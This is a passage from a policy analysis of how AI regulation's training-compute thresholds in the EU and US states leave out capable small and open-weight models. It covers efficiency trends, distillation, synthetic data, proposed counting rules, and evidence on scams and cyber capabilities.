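Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, dispute the usual explanation for the fall. They took a small modern transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, and replaced its newer components with older ones to see how much more compute it needed. Most of the newer components each reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM design, reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the separate reductions gives 21.7.

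Gundlach and colleagues then trained transformers and LSTMs of various sizes and found that the transformer's advantage grew with compute. According to Epoch AI, it was a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and 26 at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers attribute 88 per cent of the gains they could account for, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the move to transformers, and a better division of compute between model size and training text. They conclude that progress at small scales has been "far slower than previously assumed".

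These results are weak support for exempting small models, because the models tested were far smaller than those the laws would call small. The experiments used less than about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the EU's floor for general-purpose models. Every language model that matters to these laws is far larger and already benefits from both changes. The experiments also left out training after the main run and did not test better data, which Ho thinks explains much of the recent progress.

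The study gives a reason not to assume that the old rate of a factor of 3 a year will continue, since much of it may have come from applying more compute to two old ideas. Gundlach's later *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* puts progress at only a factor of 1.6 a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed. Developers of small models don't have to keep either fixed, so 1.6 is best read as a lower bound for them.

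### Three years at each rate

Suppose that training a model with a certain ability took 10^25 FLOP, the EU's upper threshold, in December 2023. If the compute needed falls by a factor of 3 each year, it would take 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP in December 2024, 1.1 × 10^24 in December 2025 and 3.7 × 10^23 in December 2026. That last figure is less than half of what the Qwen Team used to train Qwen3-4B, which runs on a laptop. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and gives the cost of renting chips at the two rates used earlier.

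| Estimate | Fall per year | Compute needed in December 2026 (FLOP) | Chip rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6 | 2.4 × 10^24 | $1.7 million to $4.2 million |
| Ho and others (2024) | 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 to $630,000 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 to $79,000 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 | 10^22 | $7,000 to $17,000 |
| Scher, expected catch-up | 20 | 1.3 × 10^21 | $900 to $2,100 |

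Even at the slowest rate, the compute required is now a quarter of the threshold. At a factor of 6 or more, it is below the 10^23 floor, so a developer normally has no duties under the general-purpose rules.

The bottom rows are hard to believe as a description of general ability over three years. Ho points out that a factor of 10 a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which "seems crazy" for two such similar designs. Comparing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4 gives a sixfold fall in compute over 21 months, or a factor of about 2.8 a year. This is probably too low, because V3 came close to the newer GPT-4o and another developer might have matched GPT-4 with less compute. A factor of 3 to 6 a year therefore seems a reasonable assumption for broad ability over several years, with faster falls on particular benchmarks.

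The American threshold of 10^26 operations has had less time to erode, because the first model estimated to pass it came out in February 2025. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, an ability that took 10^26 operations then would take about 1.3 × 10^25 by December 2026. If it falls by a factor of 10, the same ability would take about 1.5 × 10^24. Either way, a developer could reproduce it without becoming a frontier developer in California.

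### Capability per parameter

Other research examines how small a model can be for a given ability. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's capability density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its benchmark performance, divided by the model's actual number of parameters. The paper estimates the first number from a curve fitted to the benchmark performance and parameter counts of a set of reference models. A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a reference model with 12 billion has a density of 3. Among open models, density doubled about every three months.

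At that pace, density would rise sixteenfold in a year, but the trend can't have continued for long on broad measures. A later version of the density law has a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which still implies a 1,250-fold increase over three years. A 56-million-parameter model in December 2026 would then match a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2023. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) illustrates the law with a much smaller change, in which a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 matches a 70-billion-parameter one from 2023 on standard tests. That is a tenfold increase in three years, or about 2.2-fold a year.

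Density is also an unreliable guide to whether a model will cross a compute threshold, because a developer can raise density by training the same number of parameters on more text, which uses more compute. Density does show how much ability people can run on their own machines.

### How far open models trail the best

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to reach scores that closed models had already reached. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days.

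Other measures give a similar or slightly longer lag. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had averaged four months since January, up from the three months it reported in October 2025. The lag has been much longer in the past. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* puts it at 9.8 months for DeepSeek-V3, compared with 2.2 months for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

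These figures are for the best open models, which are mostly very large. The models that fit on a single graphics card are a better guide to what small ones can do. The latest edition of Epoch AI's study on this, from August 2025, found that a top gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models matching the best in the world from 6 to 12 months before. The study included models with up to 40 billion parameters. Even a model that used all 40 billion for every token would need about 42 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than the Qwen Team used for Qwen3. Practically every model that runs on a gaming card is therefore below the EU's upper threshold, and a year is a fair first estimate of how long the best benchmark scores take to reach models below that threshold.

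More recent scores suggest this is still roughly right. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog, says Qwen 3.6 27B runs on an older gaming card and scores 77.2 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. Brain Drip, an anonymous course site, gives 80.9 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5, the leading model on that test in February 2026. Neither site is a strong source. The version of Qwen that fits on the card is also compressed, so it may score slightly lower.

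### Open models against the thresholds

The next table shows where some prominent open models of 2025 and 2026 fall relative to the thresholds. Every compute figure is an estimate. Where the number of training tokens is uncertain, the estimate assumes 36 trillion, the number used for Qwen3. All figures exclude reinforcement learning after the main training run, which can add a good deal of compute.

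| Model | Parameters (total / active) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Basis of estimate | Benchmark result | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (2025) | 21 billion / 3.6 billion | 3 × 10^23 | About the same as GPT-3 | Far above GPT-3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | Below both thresholds |
| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B (2026) | 35 billion / 3 billion | 6.5 × 10^23 | Assumed tokens | 73.4% on SWE-bench Verified | Below both |
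| MiniMax M2.5 (2026) | 230 billion / 10 billion | 2.2 × 10^24 | Assumed tokens | 80.2% on SWE-bench Verified | Below both |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (2025) | 671 billion / 37 billion | 3.8 × 10^24 | Epoch AI | 65.9 on the 2025 Artificial Analysis index | Below both |
| Qwen 3.6 27B (2026) | 27 billion / 27 billion | 5.8 × 10^24 | Assumed tokens | 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified | Below both |
| GLM-5 (2026) | 744 billion / 40 billion | 8.6 × 10^24 | Assumed tokens | 77.8% on SWE-bench Verified | Probably below both |
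| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion / 49 billion | 9.7 × 10^24 | Reported tokens | Level with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the Artificial Analysis index | Too close to 10^25 to call; below 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 (2026) | 2.8 trillion / 104 billion | 2.2 × 10^25 | Assumed tokens | – | Above 10^25, below 10^26 |

The assumed number of training tokens rarely changes whether a model falls above or below the threshold. MiniMax M2.5 would reach 10^25 FLOP only after training on 167 trillion tokens, and Qwen 3.6 27B after 62 trillion. GLM-5 would reach it after 42 trillion, so its position is less certain.

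MiniMax M2.5 is the clearest example of how capable a model below the EU's upper threshold can now be. It scored less than one percentage point below Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified and was trained with perhaps a fifth of the threshold compute. The table includes Kimi K3 because of its size, and Raschka found its successor, K3.1 Pro, to be the closest to the frontier. None of these models comes near 10^26, the threshold in the state laws.

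### What the scores hide

Benchmarks probably make small open models look better than they are. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise these models for particular tests, so the real lag may be somewhat longer than 6 to 12 months. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 benchmarks, supports this suspicion for open models in general. They were 4 to 6 months behind on tests with public questions but 8 to 10 months behind on tests with private questions, which are harder to train for.

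The lag also depends on the skill. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, the top open model for cybersecurity, was 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. On long tasks, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of about 4.4 months, which means the best closed models can handle tasks about 1.7 times as long. Mozilla found little difference on tasks under eight hours. But its comparison used the best open models. A model small enough to fit on a gaming card would probably fall further behind on long tasks, because one early mistake can ruin hours of work.

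Since September 2024 the top score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, and GPT-6 Astra reached 166 in September 2026. An open model eight points behind the top score, this year's average gap, would score about 158, compared with 147 for o3, which set the record in April 2025. A model that is always a year behind the frontier may never have high-impact capabilities in the EU's sense, but for someone worried about what a downloaded model can do, a constant lag only means that the worrying capabilities arrive later.

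Factual knowledge is the clearest exception to the general trend. A network can learn to reason using fewer parameters, but an arbitrary fact, such as the year a minor museum opened, takes up space. Earlier studies estimated that a model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Li wrote 1,400 questions in seven grades of obscurity and tested whether newer models scored higher than older ones of the same size. Across 100 open models, the gain over time was about a tenth of what the densing law predicts and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

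A model with 4 billion parameters will therefore lack much of the specialist knowledge of a very large one, however well it reasons, unless its user supplies the missing facts. This limit applies to models with few parameters, but not necessarily to those trained with little compute. Li found that the total number of parameters in a mixture-of-experts model predicts its knowledge better than the number active at a time. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so a developer can build a model with room for many facts and still stay below 10^25 FLOP.

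## Which sources of capability do the thresholds leave uncounted?

Much of a small model's ability can come from computation that the thresholds don't count. A stronger model may have written the small model's training text or graded its answers, and a user may give it a web browser or let it try a problem a hundred times. Regulators could keep up with better training methods by occasionally lowering the thresholds, but this helps less when the computation happens outside the training run.

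Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind's policy newsletter described the problem in a joint analysis in 2025. When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training (the long main run on general text) made up 90 to 99 per cent of a model's training compute, and the total was a reasonable guide to ability. The analysis raises three issues with relying on it now:

- some kinds of training add far more ability per operation than others
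- developers also spend compute outside the model's own training, for example on running a teacher model
- a model's abilities in use depend on its tools and on how long it can run.

Google trains models that these laws cover, so it has an interest in how regulators count.

### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model (the student) may train on text generated by a stronger one (the teacher). In the stricter form, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the student's training text. Ordinary training uses only the token that came next. The teacher's probabilities, called soft labels, also indicate which other tokens would have been reasonable, so the student learns more from each token.

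Epoch AI's example of distillation is DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of the abilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the compute. The example shows that distillation works, but it is weak evidence of how much compute the method saves in 2026. DistilBERT is more than six years old and tiny by current standards, and BERT was built to classify text and fill in missing words, not to hold a conversation.

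Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that distillation and similar techniques can cut training compute by up to a factor of ten. One example is Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT and took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. But a model that small would have needed less compute than ChatGPT even without distillation. In a fairer comparison, between language models trained with and without distillation, the best distilled models matched the others with 60 per cent less compute, a factor of 2.5. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that the experiments behind their estimates were not designed to measure savings, so the factor of ten is best read as an upper limit.

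### Synthetic data

Synthetic data is text that a model generates for training. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, was trained partly on synthetic data from the much stronger GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that generating this data took about 25 per cent of the pre-training compute budget, but calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case because an unusually large share of its training text was synthetic.

Adding a quarter to a small model's total compute will rarely put it over a threshold. The quality of the training text matters more, and a count of operations can't measure that. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, cites a 2023 experiment in which further training on good synthetic data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's score on a standard set of school mathematics problems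 from 45 to 68 per cent, with about 2 per cent more compute. The gain was narrow, and small models still seemed less flexible than larger ones across subjects.

Some developers now use models for more than generating training text. For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI used them to create whole practice environments, with tools, tasks and marking schemes. Other developers use models to rate and filter their training text. It is unclear how much of this work a rule about "synthetic data" covers.

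### One student, three totals

Suppose a company trains a teacher model with 5 × 10^25 FLOP and a student model with 5 × 10^23. The teacher uses 400 billion parameters for each token. The student has 8 billion parameters and trains on about 10.4 trillion tokens. The teacher generates 1 trillion tokens for the student's training, some of which the company discards. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so generating the text takes 2 × (4 × 10^11) × 10^12, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

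| What counts | Total (FLOP) | Position |
|---|---|---|
| The student's own training | 5 × 10^23 | A twentieth of the EU's upper threshold |
| The student's training and the generated text | 1.3 × 10^24 | About an eighth of the EU's upper threshold |
| The student's training, the generated text and the teacher's training | 5.1 × 10^25 | Five times the EU's upper threshold, half of the American one |

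Generating the student's training text takes more compute than training the student, but counting it still leaves the student in the EU's middle tier. The student moves up a tier only if the teacher's training is counted. All of these totals are below the 10^26 threshold in the state laws.

Soft labels would take more compute. To provide them for all 10.4 trillion tokens, the teacher would need about 8.3 × 10^24 FLOP, some 17 times as much as the student's training. The two together would total 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP, not far below the EU's upper threshold. The ratio of teacher to student compute depends only on the two models' sizes, because the teacher performs two operations per parameter on each token and the student performs six. A teacher 50 times as large as its student therefore uses 50 × 2/6, or about 17, times as much compute.

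None of these totals measures what the student can do. Leaving out the teacher's training compute ignores the ability the student gained from the teacher. Including it gives the student a higher total than its teacher, although the student is usually weaker. It also counts the same training run ten times if ten students share a teacher. Erben and colleagues conclude that there is no reliable way to convert ability gained from another model into an amount of compute.

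### Reasoning training and reward models

Developers use reinforcement learning to train models to reason. The model attempts many problems, and training makes the approaches that succeeded more likely. This computation is part of the model's own training, so it usually counts toward the total. However, an operation used for reasoning training counts the same as one used for pre-training, even if it adds much more capability.

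GPT-4o scored 48 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1, at its high setting, scored 77 per cent. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, the scores were 50 and 95 per cent. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o and that the extra training probably took less than 10 per cent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the gain came from giving o1 more time to reason before it answered. Both models date from 2024, so the comparison is more useful as an illustration of the effect than as a measure of current practice.

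The evidence from DeepSeek is firmer, because the company published more about its methods. DeepSeek built R1-Zero, an experimental reasoning model, on V3's base model. During reinforcement learning, its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from about 10 to 71 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that this training used a fifth as much compute as pre-training. Adding a fifth to V3's total gives about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, still well below 10^25.

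How a regulator counts reinforcement learning can also change the total greatly. Erben and colleagues cite AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and only 10^11 to train on it. Counting only the operations used to train on moves would leave out more than 99 per cent of the computation.

Developers often have no simple way to check whether an answer is good, so they train a separate reward model to score answers. OpenAI researchers credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Building a reward model can involve generating millions of answers, and Epoch AI found that the compute used for this is not counted in the training compute total of the model that learns from the scores.

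Counting every source of capability would not always help, though, because some use very little compute. Training Tülu 405B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, on ranked pairs of answers took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, according to Erben and colleagues. That was roughly a hundred-thousandth of the model's total compute, but it modestly improved average performance.

### Tools and computation at use

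Access to tools can make a model more capable without changing its training compute. Anthropic's Claude Code turns a general model into a more capable programming assistant by connecting it to tools and databases, and OpenAI's o3 scores considerably higher with tools than without them.

Extra inference compute, the computation spent on answering, can also substitute for training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal amount per request improves a model about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute. Beyond that, most abilities stop improving, but mathematics and coding can gain more. The estimates rely on work from 2023, before reasoning models became common, so the ratio has probably changed.

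Adding inference compute to the training total would barely change that total. Qwen3-4B uses about 8 × 10^9 FLOP per token, so a thousand answers of 10,000 tokens each would take 8 × 10^16 FLOP, about a ten-millionth of the model's training compute. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore suggest converting extra inference into the training compute it replaces. Under their conversion, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could count as a 10^26 FLOP model if each request used a thousand times the normal inference compute.

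That rule might work for a company that runs its own model, but the developer of an open model doesn't know how long other people will run their copies. Erben and colleagues leave users' computation out of a threshold aimed at developers. That seems right as accounting, but it means that a model's total training computation doesn't measure what someone could do with a downloaded copy.

### What the laws count

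Only the EU has detailed guidance on counting, and its two thresholds use different totals. For the floor of 10^23, the European Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the model's parameters. For the threshold of 10^25, it generally counts all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. The student in the example therefore has a total of 5 × 10^23 for the floor and 1.3 × 10^24 for the upper threshold, provided the generated text is private.

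The Commission exempts the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, which developers may be unable to tell apart from other public text. If the data is private, the compute for discarded samples counts too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100.

| Computation | EU guidelines (10^25 threshold) | Executive Order 14110 | SB 53 and amended RAISE Act |
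|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Developer's fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Generating public synthetic data | No | Apparently not | Unclear |
| Producing a teacher's soft labels | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training the teacher | No, but see below | No rule | No, if the student is a new model |
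| Training a reward model | No | No rule | Unclear |
| Running a reward model during training | Unclear | No rule | Unclear |
| Inference and tools at use | No | No | No |

Lawyers disagree about how the EU treats distillation. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) advises that a distilled model's total must include the compute used to create the original model. This seems wrong as a rule for counting compute, because the Commission's count leaves out the original model's training.

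It may still be right about the outcome in some cases. Elsewhere in the guidelines, the Commission treats all later development by the same provider as part of one model's lifecycle, and lists distillation among the techniques that blur the boundary between models. If the company in the example made both models, the Commission could regard the student as a version of the teacher, which is already subject to the systemic-risk duties. If another company made the student, that reasoning would not apply. The guidelines do not settle whether a student with its own pre-training run is a new model.

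American law has no comparable guidance. Pistillo and Villalobos found it unclear whether even fine-tuning counted toward the threshold in Executive Order 14110. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) found no provision for inference in either the order's threshold or the EU's.

### Proposed counting rules

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes the broadest count. A developer would include everything it spends on making a model, including training a teacher model, preparing data and running experiments it later abandons. It could leave out open resources that others provide free, because their history is hard to trace and anyone can use them. Regulators might still count resources that the same developer released within, say, the previous six months. Otherwise a company could exclude part of its own work from the total by publishing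 it first.

Casper and colleagues argue that DeepSeek-V3 cost much more than the reported sum of under $6 million, because that sum left out the cost of R1, the DeepSeek model from which V3 partly learned. This example is weakened by the fact that DeepSeek built R1 on V3's own base model, so the total already included most of R1's compute. The broad rule would need a way to avoid counting such shared runs twice.

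The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI companies, recommends that developers count only end-to-end training and leave out discarded branches and repeated calculations, according to Casper and colleagues. They object that companies could then keep substantial parts of development out of the total.

Pistillo and Villalobos would instead change the legal test for particular techniques. The law would cover a distilled model whenever its teacher was above the threshold. The threshold for distilled models generally would be ten times lower, at 10^24 FLOP in the EU and 10^25 in the United States.

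One proposal would count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15 per cent of the original compute. The figure comes from a scaling law in which loss is proportional to compute to the power of −0.15. A developer needs 14.4 per cent more compute (0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144) to cut the loss by 2 per cent, the smallest change the proposal treats as statistically clear. But loss is a poor guide to the effect of reasoning training. If Epoch AI's guess is correct, the training that produced o1 added less than 10 per cent to the original compute, so this rule would have ignored it.

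Erben and colleagues recommend counting, by default, any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. They count the computation used to produce a teacher model's soft labels, but not the teacher's own training or the generation of synthetic text that could also train other models. The distinction between soft labels and synthetic text is not entirely convincing, because a fixed teacher's soft labels for a fixed text could also be reused to train other models. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the AI Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count, and the Commission chose to include it.

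Applied to the example, where the teacher writes text and the same company owns both models, the proposals give very different results.

| Counting rule | Total for the student (FLOP) | Above the EU's 10^25 threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, as Casper and colleagues describe it | 5 × 10^23 | No |
| Erben and colleagues | 5 × 10^23, or 8.8 × 10^24 with soft labels instead of text | No |
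| EU guidelines | 1.3 × 10^24 | No, unless the student is a version of the teacher |
| Casper and colleagues | At least 5.1 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pistillo and Villalobos | No single total | Covered because the teacher is above the threshold |

The proposals also differ on safety work. Casper and colleagues would exempt activities that only reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the count does not discourage them. Erben and colleagues oppose this exemption because safety training can also make a model more capable, and the two effects are hard to separate. Counting safety work would probably do little harm in most cases, which makes the simpler rule of having no exemption more attractive.

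### Can anyone trace synthetic data?

A practical argument for the companies' narrower count is that nobody can reliably trace the compute behind synthetic data. Erben and colleagues, who build on the Forum's guidance, explain why. An auditor may be unable to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or which model wrote them. UltraFeedback, a widely used collection of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed and with undisclosed compute. The compute behind each sample also depends on how many others the maker rejected, and that information can be lost once the dataset changes hands.

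This argument is strong for data that a developer downloads or buys, but weak for data that it generates itself. A company running its own teacher model knows the model's size and can record how many tokens it writes. A company that pays for another firm's model at least has the bills. Casper and colleagues would accept reasonable estimates, backed by an itemised report that regulators could audit. They also want a separate cost threshold, since a buyer has an invoice even when the seller keeps its compute secret. The EU's exemption for public data already removes many of the hardest cases, though not private datasets bought from a supplier that kept no records.

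### Do thresholds reward efficiency?

Dean Ball, who later advised the White House on AI, argued in 2024 that compute thresholds undermine themselves. In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, he compares them with American banking rules that become stricter as a bank grows. Banks generally want to grow despite the stricter rules, whereas AI companies already want to spend less on compute. A threshold gives them another reason to use less, and as they find ways to do so, increasingly capable models fall below it.

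Companies would pursue efficiency without any law, as Ball himself says. Halving the compute of a 2 × 10^25 FLOP training run saves at least $7 million in chip rental. The law adds to this incentive only for developers near the threshold. A company training a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP is already exempt from the systemic-risk duties, and one planning a run of 10^27 FLOP would have to cut its compute a hundredfold to escape them.

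Erben and colleagues add that leading developers have tended to reinvest efficiency gains in larger models, so a fixed threshold will keep covering the largest ones. This answers Ball for those models but not for small models, which keep catching up with less compute. Ball is therefore right that thresholds erode, but the law itself probably causes little of the erosion.

The incentive is more worrying when it affects what developers record as training. Moving work into a category that doesn't count may lower the total counted under the law without saving any money, as real efficiency would. Erben and colleagues warn that every definition of cumulative compute creates some incentive of this kind. There is no clear evidence that developers have chosen distillation or synthetic data for this reason, and they have a commercial motive for both, since small models are cheaper and faster to run.

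## Are models below the thresholds dangerous?

Some models below the thresholds are dangerous, at least in cybersecurity. The best open-weight models can now do the kind of hacking that led Anthropic to keep a model off general release in April 2026, and they are very probably far below the American threshold of 10^26 operations. The evidence that models small enough to fit on a laptop are dangerous is weaker. They can write convincing scams and carry out some steps of a cyberattack, but the tests described below don't show them completing one.

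A small model that matches last year's best models justifies new duties only if those models were dangerous, or if the same abilities are more dangerous in a model anyone can download than in one kept on a company's servers. Neither is obviously true for much of what chatbots do. People had been using GPT-4 for 21 months when DeepSeek released V3, which was about as good, and a second source of essays and routine computer code posed little threat. Free download matters more for abilities that the first company had to police, because banning users or withdrawing the model achieves much less once someone else publishes an equivalent.

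### Scams and fakes on ordinary hardware

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026), by a researcher at the American research organisation RAND, makes the most detailed argument that small models are dangerous. It defines a low-compute model as one with fewer than 30 billion parameters. This limits size rather than compute, but practically all such models are also below the EU's upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which a 30-billion-parameter model would reach only after training on about 56 trillion tokens.

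Puri collected scores for more than 5,000 open models from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, the main site for downloading them, and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. For a given score and date, Puri took all the models that had passed the score by then and found the largest size among the smallest quarter of them. For a score of 35 per cent, that size fell about tenfold in a year. It also fell at the four other scores Puri tried, from 30 to 50 per cent, and on each benchmark separately. The data seem to end around May 2025.

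This is much faster than the earlier example's tenfold fall over three years, and the method may explain part of the difference. Once one small model passes a score, hobbyists can upload many retrained copies of it, and every copy lowers the figure. Puri also accepts that developers may have tuned their models to the tests. A score of 35 per cent was also modest at the time, since the top model on the leaderboard had 52.

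Puri then estimated how much computing power a criminal would need to run four kinds of campaign with small models, each based on real cases:

- scam emails to about 1,000 employees of one company, ten each over two weeks, as in a 2015 fraud that cost the network-equipment maker Ubiquiti over $46 million
- about 65,000 posts from fake accounts, the size of a campaign around the Brexit referendum
- about 100,000 fake nude images, after DeepNude, a 2019 program that people downloaded over 95,000 times in its first week
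- phone calls in a cloned voice, with each reply ready within seconds.

To get the estimates, Puri measured the operations and memory traffic that each step took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip, and ran many simulations with different message lengths, image sizes and model sizes. A single V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle a large part of the estimated range. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars on eBay, would be enough for even the upper estimates. Puri had raised those tenfold to allow for work the simulation left out.

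A rough calculation supports this. A 7-billion-parameter model, at two operations per parameter for each token, needs about 9 × 10^16 FLOP to write 65,000 posts of 100 tokens each. One A100 chip could do that in five minutes at its theoretical top speed, or in about eight hours at one per cent of that speed.

But the simulation measures only the cost of the computing. It assumes that the models write well enough for the campaign to succeed, which Puri admits is "not totally proven". It also assumes that the email scammer already has access to the company's accounts, and it leaves out the work of setting up the botnet's 13,000 accounts. The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit campaign both happened before anyone had a capable language model. A small model offers such fraudsters and campaigners cheaper labour, which could lead to more campaigns like these without making a new kind possible.

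Other studies that Puri cites are better evidence on whether the output persuades or deceives people. Hackenburg and colleagues found that open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and about as persuasive as many larger models. In tests of fake faces and fake voices from very small generators, people spotted the fakes about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Evidence from real crimes is harder to use because reports rarely name the model. DeepNude is an exception, and its image model was small enough to run on ordinary hardware.

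This is good evidence that small models can help with fraud, harassment and propaganda, but much weaker evidence that the thresholds are in the wrong place, because lawmakers set them with larger disasters in mind. The Ubiquiti fraud cost less than a twentieth of the $1 billion in damage that California's law counts as catastrophic.

Puri also argues that limits on access to computing power could not stop these campaigns without disrupting legitimate work, because each of five ordinary jobs takes more computing than any of the campaigns. But Puri estimates that one of those jobs, a day's speech transcription for a 20-seat call centre, takes no more than 10^14 FLOP, while the botnet takes between 10^16 and 6 × 10^17 by the formula above, across the range of settings Puri used. The computing needs of the campaigns and of ordinary work still clearly overlap, which is enough to support Puri's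 conclusion.

### Does danger rise with size?

The thresholds are based on the assumption that models trained with more compute are more dangerous. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence on this. It reports tests of the biochemical and cyber abilities of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 405 billion parameters, with and without their safeguards. The difference in dangerous capability, which the paper calls the safety gap, was wider in larger models, and removing the safeguards substantially increased the dangerous ability available to a user.

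Developers usually train the different sizes in a model family on similar amounts of text, so compute rises with size and the finding should also apply to compute thresholds. The finding supports the presumption in relative terms, meaning that a regulator with time to examine only one model of a generation should pick the largest. But only one model in those two families, Llama 3.1 405B, is above the EU's upper threshold, and nobody in the EU has to test the others for dangerous abilities.

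A ranking by size also can't show at what size models become dangerous, because the compute needed to reach any fixed level of ability falls every year, as the estimates given earlier show. A mid-sized model from 2026 may be past a level that only the 405-billion-parameter Llama reached in 2024. Finding out requires testing recent models against an absolute standard, and several such tests now exist for cybersecurity.

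### What the best open models can do to a network

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first comparison of how well open and closed models can hack. AISI tested two open models, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. On 70 short tasks, some of which require ten years' experience in cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was five months behind the best closed models.

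AISI also tested the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model less than seven months older, while V4-Pro did worse than an older and weaker Claude. AISI had previously measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. The simulated network had no defenders, so a well-run real network would be harder to break into.

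Other estimates are similar. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the Epoch AI result for GLM-5.3 mentioned earlier. Lyptus Research estimates that open models lag closed ones by about 5.7 months, based on work on 291 tasks covered in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus also found that the length of hacking tasks that models can handle has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so on its figures an open model can handle tasks about half as long as the best closed model can.

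How alarming a six-month lag is depends on what frontier models could do six months ago. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and write programs to exploit them. Anthropic restricted access to selected organisations that would use the model to repair software. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September anyone could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind.

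Fasano and colleagues published this through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, but others also rate GLM-5.3 highly. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had already judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes a test on Firefox, whose public code lets outsiders read a security fix before the update reaches users. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

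These models could be on either side of the EU's threshold. V4-Pro is too close to call. Z.ai trained the earlier GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, fewer than the 36 trillion assumed in the earlier table, so the usual formula puts it below the threshold, at about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP, but GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 may have taken more compute. The American threshold is much higher, at 10^26 FLOP. If GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters per token, as GLM-5 does, it would need over 400 trillion training tokens to reach it. California's law therefore almost certainly requires nothing of a developer that releases such a model, and neither will New York's or Illinois's.

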